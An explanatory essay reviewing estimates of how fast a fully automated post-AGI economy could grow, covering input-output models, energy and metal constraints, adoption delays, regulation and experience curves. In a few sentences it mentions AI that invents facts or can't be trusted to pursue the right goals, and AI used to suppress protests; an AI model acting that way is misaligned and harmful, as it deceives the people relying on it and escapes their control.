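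To make $100 of machines a year, this economy needs $50 of steel. Making the steel takes $50 of machines in the mills, and making the new machines takes another $50 in the machine factories. So an economy with $100 of machines makes $100 more in a year, a growth rate of 1.0. If steel were free, the machine factories could grow at 2.0. But if $80 of the machines were in the mills, the economy would have more steel than it could use and make only $40 of new machines a year. The United States has a similar problem, with plenty of shops and offices but few machine makers. *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds in its second part that the first doubling would therefore take several years.

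The Von Neumann growth rate is the fastest rate at which every industry can grow together if the economy reinvests everything. It takes its name from the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how to calculate it. The condition is

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

where x lists the output of every industry. For each dollar of an industry's output, table A gives the inputs it uses up, D the equipment it has to replace each year, and B the capital it needs. The equation divides total output into materials, replacements and new capital. With a single industry, A is just a, B is k and D is d × k, and solving for g gives the formula above.

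With hundreds of industries, a theorem about matrices ensures that only one value of g lets all of them have positive output. That value is the maximum growth rate, and the corresponding x is the mix of industries that achieves it. An economy whose owners aim for growth over a long enough period will move close to that mix, whatever mix it starts with.

Robots alone could multiply faster than this. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that investors would put outside money into robots, so the number of robots could grow faster than their own earnings would allow. A single industry can grow this way for a while by drawing on the rest of the economy, but a whole economy can't, because it has no outside investors.

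Binder fills in the tables with official US data. The Census Bureau asks businesses what they buy, and BEA turns the answers into input-output tables. The latest detailed set covers 2017. He uses 398 industries and adds two more, one for making robots and one for running data centres. The capital data cover about $27 trillion of private buildings and equipment, to which he adds about $7 trillion of public roads, water systems and power companies.

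### Binder's estimate, step by step

The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* starts with free labour and then adds one cost at a time.

| What the calculation includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time | Growth rate if plants never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing | 0.79 | 11 months | 1.26 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.70 | 12 months | 1.20 |
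| Construction delays | 0.59 | 14 months | 0.95 |
| Consumption | 0.32 | 26 months | 0.57 |

The growth rates are continuous, so 0.59 means that output rises by 80% each year. The second column is for "emergency" operation, in which every plant works around the clock, as in wartime, but still stops for maintenance, tool changes and cooling. The last column is for plants that never stop. Binder expects robots to fall somewhere between the two, because they could do maintenance faster than human crews. With today's working hours, free labour would give a growth rate of only 0.61.

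The cost of the machine workers has little effect on growth. Binder assumes that a $30,000 robot body replaces about four full-time workers by working day and night, and that a server, which costs $425,000 including its share of the data centre, replaces about 130. A firm then needs about $7,500 of robot and $3,300 of computing equipment to replace one worker who earns $70,000 a year. In the fastest-growing mix of industries, robots and data centres together make up less than 2% of output. If both cost ten times as much per worker replaced, growth would fall to 0.46 a year and output would double in 18 months.

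Robots could turn out worse than that. A $100,000 robot that takes four times as long as a person to do the same work would cost 13 times Binder's central figure per worker replaced. The computing estimate is even less certain, because it depends on how much computing power matches a human brain, and the study he relies on gives a range spanning four orders of magnitude. Binder, replying to readers as djbinder, accepts that computing costs 1,000 times higher could hold back growth a good deal, but he expects them to fall quickly.

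Delays matter more when an economy grows fast. Steel that sits in a half-built factory for a year produces nothing while the rest of the economy nearly doubles. For a single industry, the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* describes this effect with an equation that amounts to

g = r × e^(−gτ)

where r is the growth rate without delays and τ is the time between making a piece of capital and starting to use it. Binder assumes an average wait of six months for structures and one month for equipment. Each makes up about half of the capital, so the overall average is about 0.29 years. With r at 0.70, the equation gives 0.59, the same as his full model.

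An average wait of six months corresponds to about a year of construction, because builders add materials throughout the project and use the last ones just before they finish. Growth would still be fast with much longer delays. If the average wait for structures were two years, growth would fall from 0.79 to 0.49, before accounting for the extra mining and energy. A more detailed version with separate delays for each industry gives slightly faster growth than the simple one, although it assumes that AGI eliminates builders' wait for permits.

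Finally, people would want to consume some of what the machines produced. Binder uses a standard model in which a planner weighs consumption now against more consumption later. The planner's preferred growth rate is

(g − ρ)/η

where g is the Von Neumann rate after the other adjustments, ρ is how heavily the planner discounts each year of waiting, and η is how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Values of 0.10 for ρ and 1.5 for η reproduce his results to within rounding. They imply that people would reinvest a little over half of what they could.

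Economists' estimates of η mostly run from 1 to 2. With ρ still at 0.10, output would double in 17 months if η is 1 and in 34 months if η is 2. Competition might increase reinvestment. In Binder's example, two countries start out equal, with a maximum growth rate of 0.80. If one reinvests everything and the other only half, the first will produce about twice as much as the second after two years.

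Ordinary wants would probably create enough demand for the first few doublings of output. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is over three doublings. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* doubted that people would want everything a fully automated industry could make, and asked who would buy a new car every other day. Another answered that arms races and grand ideological projects have no natural limit, but the first considered those special cases, not what people usually mean by rapid economic growth.

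### Metals, oil and electricity

Nearly all the copper that people have ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's buildings and machines would take about as much again, roughly 800 million tonnes. Miners would have to work poorer deposits. The ore they dig today is about 0.5% copper. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that by the end of the first doubling it would be about 0.37%. They would have to dig and crush more rock for each tonne of metal, and would need about

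0.5/0.37 ≈ 1.4

times as much equipment. By the time the stock of capital had grown fivefold, the ore would be about 0.25% copper and mining would need twice as much equipment per tonne as now. At ten times today's stock, the figure would be 3.3.

That last estimate is shaky. In rock with less than about 0.1% copper, the copper atoms are locked inside ordinary minerals, and extracting them may take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. A tenfold stock of capital would also need about 7 billion more tonnes of copper, while geologists estimate that 5 to 6 billion tonnes remain in the ground, including undiscovered deposits. Builders would have to replace copper with aluminium, which is plentiful, in many uses. An aluminium power line needs about 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper one but weighs half as much.

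But copper is a small part of the total. A fast-growing economy would mostly need steel, and even tenfold growth would raise the equipment needed to mine a tonne of iron by only 40%. Binder calculates that the combined effect of poorer metal ores would lower growth by about 0.02 a year. A reader worried about gold and silver, because extracting today's quantities from common rock would cost more than the entire economy produces, but expected people to use less as prices rose, although electronics need some gold.

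Oil is a more serious problem. People have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels and could recover about 1,500 billion more. Binder estimates that 500 billion of the barrels already used went into building today's capital, for example as fuel for cement works and construction machinery. Doubling that capital would take another 500 billion, or 700 billion to 1,000 billion including the oil people would burn for other purposes in the meantime. Quadrupling it would take 1,500 billion for construction alone. With current methods, oil would therefore run out between the first doubling and the second.

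Natural gas could support growth to perhaps eight or ten times today's capital, and coal to far more, but burning that much would do enormous damage to the climate. Companies already make liquid fuel from coal and gas, and making more of it would solve the oil shortage but not the climate problem.

Binder also models an economy that runs entirely on electricity. He assumes that one unit of electricity does the work of three units of fuel, because electric motors waste much less energy than engines. Total electricity use then rises by 42%. The table shows the effect on growth under emergency operation, including robot and computing costs but not construction delays. The solar and nuclear rows use projected costs for 2030.

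| Energy system | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels as now | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Solar without storage | 0.68 | 12 months |
| Fossil fuels, with oil and gas needing 5 times the capital | 0.58 | 14 months |
| Nuclear | 0.50 | 17 months |
| Solar with four hours of batteries | 0.45 | 18 months |

Solar power slows growth because it takes so much capital. According to the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a solar power system takes about 1.6 years to produce the electricity that goes into building its replacement, while a steel mill takes less than three weeks to produce the steel that goes into building another mill.

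These results make Binder's headline figure look somewhat optimistic. To get from 0.79 to 0.70, he doubles the capital that all mining needs, including oil and gas drilling, and he intends this to cover both the switch to renewable energy and poorer ores. But 0.70 is close to the result for solar without storage, which can't power factories around the clock. If the starting growth rate is between 0.45 and 0.50 instead, the same construction delays reduce it to between 0.40 and 0.44, and output doubles every 19 to 21 months. This agrees with Binder's later essay, where he says that an electrified economy would take closer to two years than one to double. Allowing for consumption as before raises the doubling time to 3 to 3.5 years.

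Four hours of batteries would not keep a factory running through the night. When a reader raised this objection, Binder agreed that a reliable supply would need more storage and that it could be expensive. Factories could buy fewer batteries if they shut down after dark, but they would then lose much of the benefit of emergency operation. An economy that rejected both fossil fuels and nuclear power would probably grow more slowly than in the last row of the table, at least until solar equipment and batteries became cheaper.

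### A simpler estimate from factory accounts

Forethought bases its preferred estimate on US manufacturing in 2022, when, Davidson and Hadshar report, manufacturers produced $2.6bn of value with $5.4bn of physical capital. At that rate, factories that made only more factories and equipment would need about two years to produce as much capital as they already had.

Both figures should be in trillions, though the error doesn't change the ratio. According to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product* (2026), manufacturers' value added in 2022 (the value of what they made minus what they bought from other firms) was $2.67 trillion.

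The $5.4 trillion capital figure appears to include intellectual property, such as software and the results of research. NIST (2024), the US standards agency, reports that this made up a third of manufacturers' capital in 2022. A new factory can use an existing design without paying to develop it again, so the estimate should leave it out. Buildings and equipment alone would come to about $3.6 trillion, which factories could produce in 16 months.

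This ratio still isn't a doubling time, because new factories would start producing before the 16 months were up, while old equipment would wear out. The one-industry formula allows for both. Value added divided by capital is the same as (1 − a)/k, so with 8% of the capital wearing out each year,

g = 2.67/3.6 − 0.08 ≈ 0.66,

and output doubles in just over a year.

Davidson and Hadshar reach a doubling time of a year or less in a different way. They expect the benefit of working day and night to outweigh the cost of robots, and they think superhuman management could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. The first adjustment is similar to Binder's. The second is much more speculative, and the earlier evidence on well-run firms doesn't support a factor of four.

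The estimate also leaves out the rest of the supply chain. Mines, power stations and freight companies would have to double too, and the $3.6 trillion doesn't include their capital. NIST calculates that manufacturers themselves added about $2.4 trillion of value in 2022, while the industries supplying them added almost $2 trillion more.

By the same calculation, the whole US economy took about 16 months to produce as much value as its private fixed assets other than housing. Those assets were worth $33.7 trillion in 2022, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets* (2025), and GDP was $25.7 trillion. Copying the assets would take longer, because most of that GDP was things like surgery and restaurant meals, which can't become part of a factory. The input-output tables account for this by listing what each industry makes and who can use it.

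Davidson and Hadshar's result isn't independent support for Binder's, because both results rely on BEA data, and Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and his colleague Constantin Arnscheidt with suggesting the approach.

### Weak points in the method

Input-output tables have worked well in the past. In 1945 Wassily Leontief, the economist who developed them, projected how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and Binder reports that the projection was within a couple of percentage points. Binder uses the tables for a much harder projection, since the fastest-growing economy he models devotes 16 times as large a share of its output to machinery as today's economy does.

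The United States also seems fairly typical. Using coarser data for 18 countries, *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds free-labour growth rates from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France at today's working hours, excluding Britain and Ireland, whose figures are unreliable. The same method gives 0.54 for the United States. Binder couldn't find good data for China, which has the most factories, but expects its growth rate to be somewhat higher because its industries use more labour and less capital.

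The dollar figures are a bigger concern. A thousand dollars might buy one large gear for a conveyor belt or a few precision gears for a robot's wrist. If the tables put both in the same industry, the calculation treats them as interchangeable, and a shortage of precision gears doesn't show up. The capital data are also less detailed than the figure of 398 industries suggests, because BEA publishes them for only about 70 groups of industries. Binder gives every industry in a group the same amount of capital per dollar of output, which is a significant weakness because capital is what limits growth in this model.

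Such averages could hide a bottleneck, most obviously in computer chips. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* argued that chip production might be too complex to double every year, however much money companies spent. Binder replied that chips need only a small share of the economy's capital, and that companies can make up for long construction times by starting more factories earlier. He conceded that a chip bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger industry, and that he hadn't examined the question in detail. His reply makes sense for an economy that has already adjusted to fast growth, but it is less convincing for the first few years, when one company makes all the most advanced lithography machines.

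The tables also treat the United States as if it made everything itself, but it imported about a fifth of the materials and parts its industries used in 2022, according to NIST. The model assumes that American industry could make those goods with typical American methods, which is doubtful for products such as advanced chips. This matters less for the world as a whole, which has no imports.

The estimate is probably too low because it holds production methods fixed at those of 2017. Those methods suit expensive workers and cheap capital, so firms buy a lot of machinery to save a little labour. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds that the free-labour growth rate of the US economy has more than halved since 1947, as factories replaced workers with equipment. Robot-run factories could go back to some of the older methods, which need less capital.

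Full automation is the assumption that matters most. Moravec's paradox is the observation that computers often struggle with physical skills people find easy. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that human labour stays necessary, even with unlimited computing power, if machines can't do one essential physical task at any finite cost. The paper assumes that such tasks exist but does not identify one. Even if they do exist, growth could be very fast for some time. Binder thinks a twentyfold expansion is possible with people still doing one task in 20. At 14 months per doubling, that would take about five years, after which the number of workers available would limit growth again.

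Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a short introduction to an interview with Binder, objects that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but offers "very little about its likelihood". The objection is fair, because the calculation assumes that AGI has arrived, capable robots exist and people have let machines take over all the work, and it gives no probability for any of these. The calculation is more useful against someone who accepts all three assumptions and still expects growth of 3% a year, which would double output in about 23 years. The physical requirements in Binder's model, including a switch to solar power with some storage, lengthen the doubling time only from 10 months to less than two years. Someone who expects 23 years has to find a much larger obstacle or explain why the owners of the machines would reinvest so little.

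## From today's economy to the first doubling, and what could slow it

An economy that can double its output every year still needs several years for the first doubling, because it has to start from today's factories. Very fast growth requires an economy that mostly makes machines, metals and buildings, but much of today's economy consists of restaurants, clinics and offices, which can't make machinery. Primary metals such as steel and aluminium make up 0.6% of American output now, but 6.7% in the fastest-growing mix of industries in *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Machinery's share would have to grow even more.

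### Growing an automated sector from almost nothing

The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* starts with a simple model. Each year investors put a share s of GDP into an automated sector, where robots staff the factories and the owners reinvest everything. Let Y be the GDP of the rest of the economy, which stays constant, and K the automated sector's capital. Then K grows at the rate

dK/dt = gK + sY

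where g is the growth rate the sector could manage without outside money. Starting from zero, after t years it reaches

K = (sY/g) × (e^(gt) − 1).

Total output has doubled once the automated sector produces as much as the rest of the economy. If the sector needs v dollars of capital for each dollar of yearly output, that happens when K = vY, which takes

t = ln(1 + gv/s) / g

years.

For g we can use 0.59 a year, Binder's growth rate after construction delays but before consumption. Erdil and Besiroglu put the US capital stock at about $70 trillion and yearly GDP at $20 trillion, so v is 3.5. Americans spend about 13% of GDP on new buildings, equipment and housing. If investors redirected all of that money to the automated sector, output would double in

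ln(1 + 0.59 × 3.5 / 0.13) / 0.59 ≈ 4.8 years.

Much smaller investments would still get there surprisingly soon.

| Share of GDP invested each year | Years until total output doubles |
|---|---|
| 13% | 4.8 |
| 5% | 6.3 |
| 1% | 9.0 |
| 0.1% | 12.9 |

Cutting the investment by a factor of ten adds about four years to the wait, because the automated sector takes that long to grow tenfold. The growth rate, g, matters more, since halving it would lengthen the wait at 13% from 4.8 years to 7.4.

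The example has two flaws, which partly cancel out. First, its capital figure includes houses and offices, so it is too high for a sector made up of factories. A sector that needed $3.50 of capital for each dollar of value it added could grow at no more than 1/3.5, or 29% a year. To grow at a rate of 0.59 a year while 8% of its capital wore out, it could need no more than about $1.50 of capital per dollar. With that change alone, the wait for output to double falls to 3.5 years. Second, 13% of GDP is too much to redirect, because a good part of that money replaces old roofs and worn-out trucks. With both corrections, using $1.50 of capital and 5% of GDP, output doubles in about five years.

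### Rebuilding the economy industry by industry

A homebuilder can't quickly switch to making machine tools, but the simple model treats every dollar of investment as equally useful. *The AI Industrial Explosion* therefore also models 71 industries separately. Each can produce only as much as its equipment allows, and the growing industries compete for the same steel, machines and electricity. The paper then calculates the fastest path to the high-growth mix of industries without letting anyone's consumption fall below today's level.

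If an economy's production goal is many years away, the best plan is to move quickly to the fastest-growing mix of industries, stay there for most of the time and switch to the desired goods near the end. The plan changes little with the choice of final goods. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, because a driver on a long journey likewise heads for the motorway first, even if it is out of the way.

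Machinery and metals double within months in this model, because the economy makes so little of them now. Construction takes somewhat longer. Electricity and other utilities take the longest, and Binder uses them to measure the size of the whole economy because every industry needs energy.

| Energy output compared with today | Plants run as they do now | Plants run around the clock |
|---|---|---|
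| 2 times | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 4 times | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| 8 times | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

With plants running around the clock, the first doubling takes 2.4 years, the second 1.4 and the third 1.1. By the third doubling, the economy has nearly reached the fastest-growing mix. These figures include the cost of robots and computing. At today's working hours, free labour would bring the first doubling forward by only about two months.

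Tearing down shops and offices for their materials wouldn't help much either. The United States has about $50 trillion of buildings and equipment, but people are using most of it, and much of the rest is housing. Even if builders could recover an unrealistically large share of that $50 trillion, energy output would double only a few months sooner.

The table assumes that new equipment starts work immediately and that people consume no more than they do today. Keeping consumption at that level would require investing over 60% of output by the second year and almost 90% by the fourth, which Binder doubts any real economy would do. He therefore repeats the calculation with construction delays and a limit on the share of output invested. In all of these cases, plants run around the clock.

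| Limit on share invested | Average construction delay | First doubling of energy | Second doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 months | 4.3 years | 2.3 years later |
| 50% | 1 year | 5.8 years | 2.6 years later |
| 30% | 6 months | 5.3 years | 3.2 years later |
| 30% | 1 year | 6.7 years | more than 3.3 years later |

Binder considers four to five years the most likely range for the first doubling. If it took 4.3 years, energy output would grow by an average of 17% a year, well below the 30% that counts as explosive for GDP. During the second doubling, it would grow by about 35% a year.

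Growth of 17% a year is fast but not far beyond what has happened before. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that China has sustained growth of around 10% a year and has reached about 15% in single years. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) replies that China was catching up from a low base. The essay compares this with a car, whose passenger can survive going from 0 to 60 miles per hour in four seconds, but not from 60 to 600. China could also copy methods that richer countries had already worked out, but the economy in Binder's model can rely on existing methods too, since it only builds more of the factories that already exist. The comparison with China makes the first doubling more believable than the later ones, which have no precedent.

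Binder's model has more than 20 million robots around the fourth year, which also seems feasible. Epoch AI's plausible case for humanoid production starts with factories making 200,000 a year and reaches almost the same total if growth continues at the same rate for a fourth year.

The range of four to five years is still rather optimistic because it requires every plant to run day and night. At today's working hours, the first doubling takes 4.3 years even without delays, and six-month delays would probably push it to about six years. The model also leaves out the extra equipment needed to mine poorer ores and replace oil and gas. Most importantly, it starts when machines can do all the work. If capable robots arrive three years after AGI, those three years come before the model's starting point. Firms would probably use that time to build robot factories, data centres and power stations,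 so the economy would already have begun to shift toward the right mix.

### Delays from slow adoption and permits

Even when robots work well, firms won't all buy them at once. If this adds three years to a first doubling that takes four or five, it makes the time between AGI and explosive growth much longer. Binder calls a few years of slow adoption a "rounding error" because nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That description is reasonable for predicting the calendar year of an industrial explosion, but not for estimating how long after AGI it will come.

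Binder also expects adoption to be quick. Firms took up generative AI faster than personal computers or the internet, and he thinks AGI would spread more like a wave of skilled workers looking for jobs than like the car. This comparison works better for software than for robots, which have to be built, installed and repaired. In the simple model, slow adoption by investors lowers s, the share of GDP they invest. If they invest 1% instead of 13%, output takes about four years longer to double.

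In *The Great Inflection*, a 2023 debate in Asterisk, Clancy and Besiroglu disagree about how much such obstacles matter. Matt Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, expects "a billion little bottlenecks". For example, a robot might have to learn a trade as slowly as a human apprentice if nobody has recorded how the work is done. Crops need a season to grow. Builders need planning permission and environmental assessments, and plumbers, engineers and doctors need licences.

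Besiroglu answers that people could spend money to save time. Engineers could test dozens of rocket designs at once, instead of launching one, watching it blow up and launching an improved one a year later. Better simulations could replace some tests. Clancy finds such replies speculative, and nobody knows how much AI could learn from experiments run side by side. But the first doubling in Binder's model doesn't depend on new inventions, so slow research matters less here than delays at planning offices.

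Waiting two years for a permit would delay a power station by two years but tie up very little steel or machinery, and companies that saw the boom coming could apply early. Permits would therefore delay the first doubling more than they slowed later ones, as long as planning offices could handle twice as many applications each year. AI could write and check the paperwork, but someone would still have to decide whether to approve projects such as dams.

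Automation could also take a long time, especially if physical jobs turn out to be much harder to automate than desk jobs. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this one of the better objections to explosive growth, but they think full automation could plausibly take 30 to 40 years at most once AI noticeably speeds up growth. If output rose 10,000-fold, it would grow by an average of 30% a year over 35 years, compared with only 12% a year over 80 years.

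They add that output would rise slowly at first and then very quickly, because the last tasks to be automated hold back everything else. This is a good reason to expect explosive growth eventually, but it also means that the fast growth could come decades after AI mastered office work.

### Ceilings from work that only people do

Some tasks may never be automated. People might prefer a human therapist or teacher, just as they watch human chess players even though computers play better. Laws might require a human judge. Companies might also refuse to let AI make important decisions because they can't trust it to pursue the right goals, or because it invents facts.

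By Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, partial automation could raise output by at most a factor of (1/f)^(1/(1 − σ)), where f is the fraction of tasks left to people and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

| Tasks left to people | No substitution (σ = 0) | σ = 1/3 | σ = 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 times | 89 times | 36,000 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 32 times | 3,200 times |
| 25% | 4 times | 8 times | 128 times |

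The top left figure is Binder's claim that production could grow twentyfold with people still doing one task in 20. The claim is cautious in assuming no substitution, but it also assumes that workers can move to wherever the remaining tasks are. Under the same assumptions, production could double only twice if a quarter of tasks were left to people.

Erdil and Besiroglu consider it pessimistic to assume that a quarter of tasks stay unautomated and that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one third, though less pessimistic if AI proves hard to control. Even under these assumptions, output could rise eightfold. That would count as explosive growth if it took about eight years or less, but not if it took twenty.

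Which tasks are left to humans matters as much as how many. Binder points out that a machine economy doesn't need robot babysitters or singers to keep growing. If people insisted on human teachers and nurses, GDP might grow slowly while mines and factories doubled every year or two. But if machines couldn't repair conveyor belts, the factories would slow down too.

Clancy argues from history that the work automation leaves to people is usually enough to hold growth back. Machines have taken over the jobs of dockers, assembly-line workers and clerks who did calculations by hand, yet US growth per person has stayed near 2% a year for more than a century. He explains this with a model by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, in which an invention requires many different tasks, all of them essential.

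Suppose machines take over 1% of those tasks each year. The people who did them move to the remaining tasks, which now have about 1% more workers. But inventions keep getting harder to make, so each task also needs 1% more work than the year before. The two changes cancel out and growth stays the same. If machines suddenly took over half the tasks, twice as many people could work on the rest and progress would be twice as fast, which is still far short of a tenfold increase.

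In the same model, growth does explode if machines take over tasks much faster, or if they take over all of them. Besiroglu expects both. Earlier machines did one narrow job each, and firms had to reorganise around them. AI that can do whatever a person can do could take over many jobs at once, with less reorganisation. The history Clancy describes is therefore good evidence about AI that spreads gradually from task to task, but weak evidence about full automation. His view could still hold if people kept finding new tasks as fast as AI took over the old ones, but Besiroglu sees no reason why there would always be tasks left for humans.

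Weak demand could also limit growth. The Foundation for American Innovation essay argues that if owners spent all their income on more machines, production would run far ahead of consumption, profits would collapse and the new factories would stand empty like China's ghost cities. Binder's model leaves out this risk because its planner can't go bankrupt. A glut is unlikely to stop the first doubling or two, because people would probably want that much more output. But investors who feared a glut might invest less, which would delay the start.

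According to the same essay, diminishing returns will keep any burst of growth short. In Qatar, its example, employers can bring in almost unlimited numbers of foreign workers, so each extra worker is worth little to them. This happens when workers increase faster than machines and buildings. In a fully automated economy all three can grow together, and land would be the main input that doesn't keep up. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that towns and cities cover only about 1.5% of the Earth's habitable land, so even land leaves room for several doublings.

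### Could governments or voters prevent it?

Delays and ceilings still allow some fast growth, but a ban on robot factories, or on the AI that runs them, could prevent it altogether if enough countries joined and kept it in force.

Binder doubts that they would, and writes that "someone would say yes." If one American state banned the robots, its neighbours would get the factories and the money. If the United States gave them up and China didn't, China would soon have a far larger industry. Even if both agreed to stop, they would have to hold back every other country for as long as the technology existed.

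He illustrates the pressure with two economies that double every year. If one starts two years earlier, it produces four times as much as its rival. But the advantage would be much smaller during the first doubling. If energy output takes 4.3 years to double and grows slowly at first, a country two years ahead would have less than 1.4 times as much energy. Governments would therefore have the least to lose by waiting at the very beginning, so that is the best time for an agreement. However, output of machinery, and perhaps of weapons, would grow much faster than output of energy, so a government watching its rival's drone factories might not feel it could wait.

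Erdil and Besiroglu look for a precedent in England's attempt to keep the Industrial Revolution to itself. From the 1780s to the 1840s, it banned the export of important machines and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers got machines, blueprints and people out anyway, and Parliament eventually repealed the bans. The episode shows that such knowledge leaks. It is much weaker evidence of what happens when a country doesn't want the technology itself, because England was using the technology at home.

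Nuclear power, gene drives and the genetic modification of humans are closer comparisons, because opposition has arguably slowed them in countries that could have gone further. Besiroglu mentions them in the debate with Clancy. He thinks AI would be harder to hold back, since it could raise output many times over and the cost of training a given model falls by about 60% a year. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $10,000 in ten years, so a government would have to watch a great many people to enforce a ban.

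This argument is strong for software but weaker for industry. Someone could hide a small AI model on a few computers, but not a country's second electricity grid or a steelworks the size of a town. To prevent an industrial explosion, inspectors would only need to notice new mines, power stations and factories, not catch every hobbyist. Governments might still not act on what the inspectors saw. Erdil and Besiroglu expect something like nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without ending it.

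Governments can move quickly when they are alarmed. As Binder mentions, the US government put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release because the model was so good at hacking. But those controls were temporary, and a ban on robot factories would have to last for decades.

Public opposition might matter less if AI also changes who holds power. Besiroglu warns that owners could put data centres far from cities, where they would be harder to sabotage, and that governments could use AI to suppress protests. People who lost their jobs could no longer threaten to strike. He considers this possibility very unfortunate, but it would help those who profit from growth shape the rules. Clancy objects that the argument assumes AI is already extremely powerful. If other bottlenecks kept it weaker, workers and voters would keep their influence.

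The Foundation for American Innovation essay argues that today's courts, planning systems and property rights can't cope with growth at 30% a year, and that anyone who expects such growth is therefore also predicting that many of those institutions will be swept aside. Some of the new power stations and mines would have to go where people now live or farm. Governments could force those people to sell, as they already do for motorways, but they would have to do so far more often.

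### Whether the obstacles add up

Clancy expects a combination of bottlenecks to prevent explosive growth, though he doesn't think any single one would. One industry might be short of materials, another short of data, and a third waiting for regulatory approval. Industries that escaped all of these problems would grow very fast, but their products would become cheap and soon make up only a small share of GDP.

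Erdil and Besiroglu give each of their nine objections a range of probabilities. They put the chance that regulation blocks explosive growth at 10–33%, and give the same range to scarce resources, slow automation, problems controlling AI and errors in measuring output. The other four, including human preferences and physical limits, get 1–10% each. If we take the middle of every range and treat the nine as independent, the chance that none of them blocks explosive growth is

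0.785⁵ × 0.945⁴ ≈ 0.24.

Yet they put the overall chance at about a half, because they expect the obstacles to be correlated. If AI turned out to be very good at solving problems, it would find substitutes for scarce materials, automate the last tasks sooner and give governments more reason to relax the rules, whereas all of those obstacles would be harder to overcome with less useful AI.

This is a good reason not to multiply the probabilities, but it applies more to engineering problems than to political ones. A more capable AI would make it easier to replace copper with aluminium, but it might also frighten people more and so make a ban more likely.

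Clancy's accumulation argument is also stronger for GDP than for physical growth. Hospitals, schools and courts make up a large part of GDP, and each has its own licences, customs and interest groups. An industrial explosion could go ahead even if these sectors changed little, but mines, power stations, construction firms and factories would have to overcome their own obstacles at roughly the same time, in at least one large country or group of trading partners.

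## How better technology could shorten the doubling time

*The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that a fully automated economy using 2017 production methods would double in about a year. But an economy growing that fast would build enormous numbers of robots, machine tools and power stations, and manufacturers usually find cheaper ways to make things as they make more of them.

### Experience curves

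In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright noticed that the cost of an aeroplane fell by about the same percentage each time the total number ever built doubled. An experience curve describes this pattern:

c = c₀ × (z/z₀)^(−α)

where c is the cost of one unit, z is the number ever made, c₀ and z₀ are their values today, and α measures how quickly manufacturers learn. Each doubling of z multiplies the cost by 2^(−α). For Wright's aeroplanes that factor was about 0.8, according to *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021). Since 0.8³ is 0.51, three doublings roughly halved the cost.

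*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six such formulas on the history of 62 technologies, and Wright's gave the best forecasts. But it doesn't work for everything. *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) points out that minerals and fossil fuels mostly haven't become cheaper in the long run. The curve also applies only to products already on the market, a stage humanoid robots have barely reached. Before that stage, costs may even rise.

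It is also unclear how much of the saving comes from experience and how much from general technical progress over time. When production grows smoothly, experience builds up steadily too, so the two explanations give similar forecasts, as *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) shows. The Second World War offers a better test, because military demand had little to do with what weapons cost. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer found in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022) that experience and general progress mattered about equally.

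An industrial explosion would fit many doublings into a few years, leaving less time between them for general progress. Suppose that a product's cumulative output used to double every five years, that each doubling cut its cost by 20%, and that half of that reduction came from general progress. If cumulative output now doubles every year and general progress continues at its old pace, each doubling cuts the cost by only 12 or 13%. Halving the cost then takes about five doublings instead of three. AGIs doing research would probably speed up general progress too, so five is a pessimistic estimate.

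### From cheaper robots to faster growth

If robots cost half as much to make, the same amount of industry can make twice as many of them each year. Forethought concludes that their growth rate would double. Davidson and Hadshar wanted an experience curve for robots to estimate how often the cost would halve, but the only figure they found came from the investment firm ARK Invest, which didn't provide its raw data, so they also looked at other industries.

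| Sector | Doublings needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |
| Robots, according to ARK Invest | 1 |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2–5 |
| Whole economy | 3 |
| Chemicals | 1–10 |
| Energy | 2–10 |
| Farming | 2–10 |

From this they estimate that the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. The table's rows for chips, farming and the whole economy measure research spending, while the other rows measure units produced. Applying those three rows to robots assumes that research spending on robots doubles whenever the number of robots does.

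Better data on robots would be hard to collect now. Binder gives a price of about $13,500 for Unitree's child-sized G1, while The Robot Report cites a leading developer that puts the cost of a humanoid at several hundred thousand dollars. If the average price fell next year, it might only mean that more buyers had chosen small robots.

The table below takes the middle estimate of three doublings and starts from a doubling time of one year.

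| Doublings | Time each one takes | Years since the start | Output compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st to 3rd | 1 year | 3 | 8 times |
| 4th to 6th | 6 months | 4.5 | 64 times |
| 7th to 9th | 3 months | 5.25 | 512 times |
| 10th to 12th | 6.5 weeks | 5.6 | 4,096 times |

Each group of three doublings takes half as long as the one before, so the total time can never exceed six years. If the pattern never broke, output would become infinite by then. This would happen after two years if costs halved with every doubling, and after ten if they halved with every five doublings. Nothing physical can become infinite, so the pattern has to end at some point.

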